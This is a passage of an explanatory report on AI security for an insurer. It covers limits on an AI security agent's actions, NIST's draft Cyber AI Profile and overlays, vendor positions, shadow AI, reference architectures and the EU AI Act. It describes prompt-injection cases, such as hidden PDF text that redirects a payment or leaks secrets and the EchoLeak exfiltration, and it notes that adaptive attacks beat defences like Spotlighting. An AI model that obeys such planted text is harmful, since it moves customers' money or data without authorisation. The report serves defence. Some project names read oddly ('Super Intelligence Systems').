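| Hold a suspicious email | A message arrives late | AI, and staff can ask for its release |
| Make one handler log in again | About a minute's work | AI, up to a daily limit |
| Disconnect one handler's laptop | Half an hour or more | AI with independent evidence, otherwise a person |
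| Lock an administrator's account or cut off the AI gateway | Many people stop work, perhaps including the SOC | A person on call |
| Wipe a machine | Evidence and unsaved work are gone for good | A person, after copying the disk |

Forcing a new login shows why reversibility matters. If the AI did this for all 110 flags in the earlier example, staff would lose less than two hours a day in total, compared with 50 hours if it disconnected their laptops. A new login wouldn't stop an intruder who controls the laptop, but it could stop one who has only a stolen session, provided the login requires a physical key.

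The daily limit protects against a malfunctioning model as well as a manipulated one. Reaching the limit should trigger an immediate alert to a person, since an attacker could set off dozens of false alarms to use it up before the real attack begins.

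## How much must change: NIST's drafts and the positions of practitioners and vendors

Most of the limits on the insurer's SOC tools, such as read-only access and a person on call, are older than language models. Security specialists disagree about how much of AI security such existing controls can cover. If they mostly suffice, the insurer needs a list of what AI changes; otherwise, it may have to rebuild how its systems pass data and permissions to each other. NIST has chosen to write the list, but had not finished it nearly a year after its first draft.

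### One entry in the draft Cyber AI Profile

Many companies organise their security around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary set of 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve. The outcomes fall under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which describes what AI changes about each outcome.

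They did this for three aims. "Secure" means protecting the company's own AI systems, "defend" means using AI for cyber defence, and "thwart" means withstanding attackers who use AI. They also gave each outcome a priority from 1 (most urgent) to 3 under each aim. This is the entry on access permissions, with examples from the insurer added:

| Aim | Priority | What the draft adds | Example at the insurer |
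|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | AI systems may need new permission policies because they interact in unpredictable ways | The claims assistant has its own permissions, separate from the handler's |
| Defend | 2 | AI can flag unusual logins, and companies should regularly review what defensive agents may do | The SOC checks every quarter which mailboxes its investigating agent can read |
| Thwart | 1 | No new practice, but good access policies matter more when AI helps attackers guess credentials at scale | Staff log in with physical keys, and the system limits failed attempts |

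A note covering all three aims recommends least privilege for agents. The entry is a sensible checklist but gives little help with design. For example, it doesn't explain how to limit the assistant's permission to one claim. A short-lived token naming that claim would do this.

The draft has six entries on identity and access, which makes 18 combinations of entry and aim. For ten of them, the advice is that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Those ten include all six under "thwart" and four of the six under "secure". The other two under "secure" cover identities and permissions for AI systems, and both have top priority. NIST evidently thinks that attackers with AI mostly call for familiar precautions, while a company's own agents call for something new in a few places. (The count slightly understates the new advice, because some of it is in the general notes.)

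### What practitioners wanted changed

NIST held a workshop on the draft in January 2026 and collected more than 1,400 comments. According to NIST, participants supported the project but wanted more examples involving agents, and they found AI systems hard to test. They also asked NIST to avoid overly specific advice, which would soon be out of date, and to provide use cases and practical help for small organisations. These requests are difficult to combine. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the Profile's stability over time, governance and consistent terms among the main themes.

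Commenters found the priorities unclear. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a follow-up session in April, proposed dropping them because priorities differ between industries and change quickly. This suits a bank with its own risk department, but a small insurer would have to consider 318 combinations of outcome and aim with no suggested order.

NIST also considered replacing the priorities with a scale (minimal, significant or substantial) of how far AI-specific practice differs from traditional practice. It preferred to have no scale at all, which is a pity because this one would have shown companies directly how much they have to change. But the scale might have been hard to apply. A mock-up in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) had "substantial" beside an entry for which standard practices apply, though this was presumably a placeholder.

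Some commenters thought the phrase about standard practices hid real differences. NIST now prefers to write that it identified "no AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations". Its example is the encryption of stored model weights, which it considers no different from encrypting any other stored data. That is true while the weights are on disk, but the encryption entry omits that the model server has to decrypt them to use them and that their size makes bandwidth limits useful against theft.

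NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), prepared for a second session, on agents and zero trust, considers whether to put advice on agents in a separate section or spread it through the Profile. NIST prefers to add advice on agents only to the entries where agents make the most difference. The essay's examples are more concrete than those in the December draft and include transaction limits, isolated environments for running tools, and records that connect each action to the request and approval behind it. NIST also suggests retesting an agent after an incident before restoring its access, which a company in a hurry to restore its claims assistant could easily skip.

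Commenters disagreed most directly about AI bills of materials. Some considered them necessary for audits, while others wanted NIST to leave out the term because the standards and tools are immature. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) for the third session proposes defining them as a supplement to ordinary software bills of materials. It offers 14 possible fields, including system prompts, the documents a model retrieves and a hash of the weights. The insurer could fill in most of these for its claims model. NIST also plans to issue the final Profile as a spreadsheet as well as a PDF, which would at least let the insurer filter those 318 combinations.

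### The overlays that have not appeared

The Profile covers what a company should achieve. For how to achieve it, NIST plans a set of overlays for SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls. An overlay selects controls for a particular situation, changes them where necessary and adds guidance, as NIST explains. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project's page, lists five proposed uses:

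| Use | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Adapting and using generative AI | An assistant that drafts replies to customers |
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | A model that scores claims for signs of fraud |
| Using a single agent | The claims assistant, when it looks up details and queues payments |
| Using several agents together | One agent that reads estimates and another that updates the claim |
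| Developing AI | The data scientists who fine-tune the claims model |

So far the planned changes look modest. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline for predictive AI with 11 sample controls. It planned to add guidance to all 11 and a suggested setting to one, on vulnerability scanning, but didn't mark any of the requirements themselves for change. For least privilege, a typical example, NIST assumes the company already applies the control and adds guidance to work out the minimum access for models and pipelines as well as for users.

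This is decent evidence that ordinary controls can be extended to cover predictive AI. It's weaker evidence about agents, because they can take actions such as making payments, while a fraud model only produces a score. NIST also assumes that the company already has the catalogue's "moderate" set of controls in place. A company without them would have to implement them first, which could be much more work than anything in the overlay.

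NIST's schedule has slipped repeatedly. After NIST published its concept paper in August 2025, Digital Health Insights reported that a first draft would follow early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began that October. In January 2026, NIST aimed to release the first draft between April and June and to finish every volume in 2027 if resources allowed. By early December 2026, the project page still had only the concept paper and the January outline. The volume on agents, which the insurer needs most, is last in the planned order.

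The Profile has stalled too. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* project page listed the Profile's status as "Reviewing Comments", and NIST had not released the next draft. The insurer can use the existing drafts as checklists, but it shouldn't put off decisions about agents until the overlays arrive.

### AI as ordinary software

The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, sees the least need for change. Commenting on NIST's first plans for the Profile in 2025, West and Kotz wrote for the Coalition that advances in AI do not "necessarily require fundamental changes" to how organisations handle security. They argue that AI is software, so most established ways of securing software still apply. NIST's overlay team also expects the controls for AI to "largely be similar" to those for other software.

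The incidents support this view better than the Coalition's comments did. The attacker got into LiteLLM with a key that had not been revoked, Ray was exposed because it did not require a login, and attackers used stolen tokens to get into the Salesforce accounts of Drift's customers. None of these attackers needed to manipulate a model. A company that spent its whole security budget on AI-specific products could still have been a victim of all three.

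EchoLeak is the obvious counterexample to the Coalition's view, since data could leak even though every access check gave the correct result. Some of NIST's commenters argued more generally that prompt attacks and training data bring risks that standard controls don't cover. A defender of the view could answer that ordinary measures still limit the damage. For example, blocking outside images is a routine web setting, and taking account numbers only from verified records is normal payment practice.

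That answer is right about the tools, but only someone who knows about prompt injection would realise that images in an assistant's chat window need to be blocked. The Coalition seems to have accepted this. In its comments on the December draft, it asked for clearer treatment of autonomous agents and their identities, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which runs the Coalition.

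### Additions to familiar frameworks

Most organisations that have told NIST what they want favour adding to existing frameworks. NIST (2025) summed up the early comments on the Profile partly as "Don't re-invent wheel". In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reviewed more than 80 submissions that NIST received in March 2026 after asking how to secure agents. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) were among those who supported it.

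One good argument for this is that companies and their auditors already know these frameworks, and a separate one for AI would make them document the same login system twice. The submissions also identify places where the old text doesn't fit. Anthropic and Microsoft both pointed out that US government definitions of a security incident don't suit an agent that causes harm while acting within its permissions. If the white text in the PDF redirected a payment, the insurer's log would show an authorised assistant using an authorised tool. Under a definition that requires unauthorised access, perhaps nobody would have to report it.

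In separate comments on agents, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned that static or rarely updated frameworks will struggle to keep pace, and NIST's own delays support this warning. Supporters can reply that broadly defined outcomes go out of date slowly. The advice to give an agent only the access it needs will probably remain useful through several generations of models, even if the recommended token format doesn't. Companies can also use the older frameworks while NIST works on the additions.

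Wallsten and Oh Lam are also concerned that NIST would give one supplier a lasting advantage if it chose that supplier's design for agent identity. Even a voluntary NIST standard can become a condition of government contracts and insurance cover, and courts may use it to judge whether a company was negligent. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't think any one company can dominate yet, because the submissions came from firms in many parts of the market. The risk is still a reason for NIST to specify what an agent's identity must prove and leave the method open.

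### Enforcement outside the model

Perplexity, CrowdStrike, Elastic and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, want more than extra guidance. They told NIST that an agent needs at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model, ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same request. CSET and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, cited tests in which adaptive attackers got past defences more than 90% of the time. Boston Consulting Group argued that companies should worry more about what the system around a model is allowed to do than about what the model can generate.

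Google's Beyond Zero takes the same idea further by checking each action in context. Some government users also want early design changes. ATARC's *Operationalizing Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), which draws on a roundtable about federal agencies' use of AI, argues for building security into AI adoption from the start rather than adding it later.

An outside layer can enforce only the rules someone has written, and strict rules make agents less useful. In one test, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed under a third of the ordinary tasks. This objection is serious for a general office assistant but matters much less for the insurer's payments, where a single rule about account numbers prevents the worst outcome and rarely interferes with legitimate work.

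It's also debatable how new such a layer is. NIST's catalogue already has an access enforcement control, which the agency has proposed for the predictive AI overlay. On paper, NIST could therefore meet much of this demand by adding guidance to it. The main disagreement is over spending. Writing guidance costs almost nothing, but routing every tool call through a new checkpoint could take the insurer's developers months. That work seems justified for any tool that can move money or send data outside the company, but harder to justify for one that only searches the staff handbook.

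### Holding back some uses

David C of the UK's NCSC, who takes the most cautious view, says a language model may be the wrong tool for a job if the company can't accept the remaining risk of prompt injection. The NSA and its partners are similarly strict about training data. They advise organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly.

Researchers at Princeton made a related argument to NIST, but asked for better tests rather than a ban. They said critical infrastructure needs 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, which today's agents don't provide. The insurer isn't critical infrastructure, but the agents used by its 300 handlers could take 120,000 actions a day. If those percentages applied to each action, 99.9% would mean 120 failures a day and 99.999% about one. Failed searches would only be a nuisance, but 120 wrong payments a day would soon end the project.

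Restrictions also have drawbacks, because staff lose time that a useful tool would have saved and some will turn to an unapproved one. The best response is to restrict particular actions instead of the whole assistant. Docusign, which sells electronic signature software, described to NIST an agent that renews a million-dollar contract without a checkpoint. The company wants human oversight to increase with the stakes, which would let the agent draft the renewal but not sign it. The insurer could likewise let the assistant prepare any payment but require a handler to release large ones.

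### What the companies sell

Many of the proposals match their authors' products.

| Who made the proposal | What it sells or does | What it asked NIST for |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Cloud computing and AI services | Additions to existing frameworks |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing, AI assistants and security software | Additions to existing frameworks, and a new definition of an incident |
| Okta | Software for managing logins and identities | Treatment of agents as "first-class digital identities" |
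| GoDaddy | Internet domain names | A naming service for agents that relies on domain names |
| Elastic | Search and security monitoring software | A SOC that learns agents' normal behaviour and isolates suspicious ones |
| CrowdStrike | Security software and services | Enforcement outside the model |
| Perplexity | An AI search engine and browser | Enforcement outside the model |
| Cognition | AI coding agents | Virtual machines, not containers, for isolating agents |
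| CSET | Policy research | Additions to existing frameworks, and better standards for logging |

A company that sells identity software may well be right that agents need identities, and it probably knows the subject better than most, but its view of which problem is most urgent should carry somewhat less weight. Agreement between companies with different products is more informative. Cognition's preference for virtual machines is also fairly credible, because stronger isolation makes its own agents more expensive to run. The flaw in NVIDIA's container toolkit also supports that preference.

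The views of companies that mainly use AI are harder to find in this debate. JPMorgan Chase and the American Bankers Association sent submissions, but the positions that Wallsten and Oh Lam highlight come mostly from suppliers and their trade associations. NIST's workshop brought in government, business and academia, but its report gave their views without names. Participants made more modest requests than the vendors did, such as consistent terms, worked examples and a clear answer to who is accountable when an AI system fails.

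### Staff who use AI anyway

The workshop's participants also worried about "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval. If a claims handler pastes a customer's medical letter into a personal chatbot account, the insurer's gateway, permissions and logs don't cover it.

IBM, which sells security products and consulting, sponsored a 2025 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, of 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach. One in five reported a breach involving shadow AI. About 63% either had no policy for governing AI or were still writing one. The most quoted result is that 97% of organisations with a breach of their AI models or applications lacked proper access controls for AI.

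That 97% applies only to the 13% of the sample that reported such a breach, or about 78 organisations. The study also had no comparison group of companies without breaches. If most of those companies also lack access controls for AI, the figure is weak evidence of what caused the breaches. It is better evidence that these controls are rare than that their absence explains 97% of incidents.

The insurer can get a more useful number from its own web logs, which record how many employees connect to AI services outside the gateway, and from expense claims, which may reveal paid subscriptions. Neither source covers personal phones, so the result is a minimum. Handlers who use outside tools to summarise long letters evidently need a summariser, and providing an approved one will probably reduce the problem more than another warning email.

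### Two reference architectures

A reference architecture is a general design that companies can adapt. Microsoft organises its version by stages of the AI pipeline, from data collection to monitoring after release. For each stage, it lists likely attacks, countermeasures and usually the Microsoft products that provide them. Google's Secure AI Framework, introduced in 2023, starts from six broad principles, such as extending existing security foundations to AI and judging an AI system's risks in the context of the business process it serves.

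Microsoft's version is easier to turn into a list of tasks. One of its scenarios is an attack that companies could easily overlook. Someone tampers with the data used to test a model, which then passes its tests but fails badly on some real cases. Microsoft recommends taking test data from two sources, recording hashes of it and blocking the release if results for any group of cases vary too much. The insurer could do this with any supplier's tools. It could also adopt Microsoft's rule against deploying unsigned models.

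The design is weaker on prompt injection. In another scenario, hidden text in a PDF makes an assistant leak secrets, which is almost exactly the insurer's problem. Microsoft responds with Spotlighting, a detector called Prompt Shields, and alerts. Spotlighting nearly always failed in the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues. Elsewhere Microsoft recommends strictly limiting which tools a model can call and running those tools in isolated environments. Those measures belong in the PDF scenario too, because they still work after an injection succeeds.

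Google's framework depends less on one supplier's products and divides responsibility better. Its risk map separates the duties of organisations that create models from those of organisations that use them. The insurer does both, since it fine-tunes its claims model and buys access to an outside one for general writing. But the framework's principles are too general to show an engineer which port to close or which setting to change, so the insurer would need other guidance for that. It could reasonably use Google's map to check for missing risks and Microsoft's stages to assign the tasks, then choose products separately.

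### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes security a legal duty for some AI systems. High-risk systems must have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and inputs designed to fool the model. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The duty on these developers has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce it from August 2026.

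The Act originally set most of its high-risk rules to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for the uses that the Act lists and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company planning around these dates should confirm the timetable in force with its lawyers.

The list of high-risk uses includes assessing risks and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It doesn't include checking a burst-pipe claim, so the claims assistant probably falls outside these rules. If the insurer later used the same model to price health policies, it would have to meet the rules. Producing records of training data and access would then be much easier if the insurer had kept them from the start.
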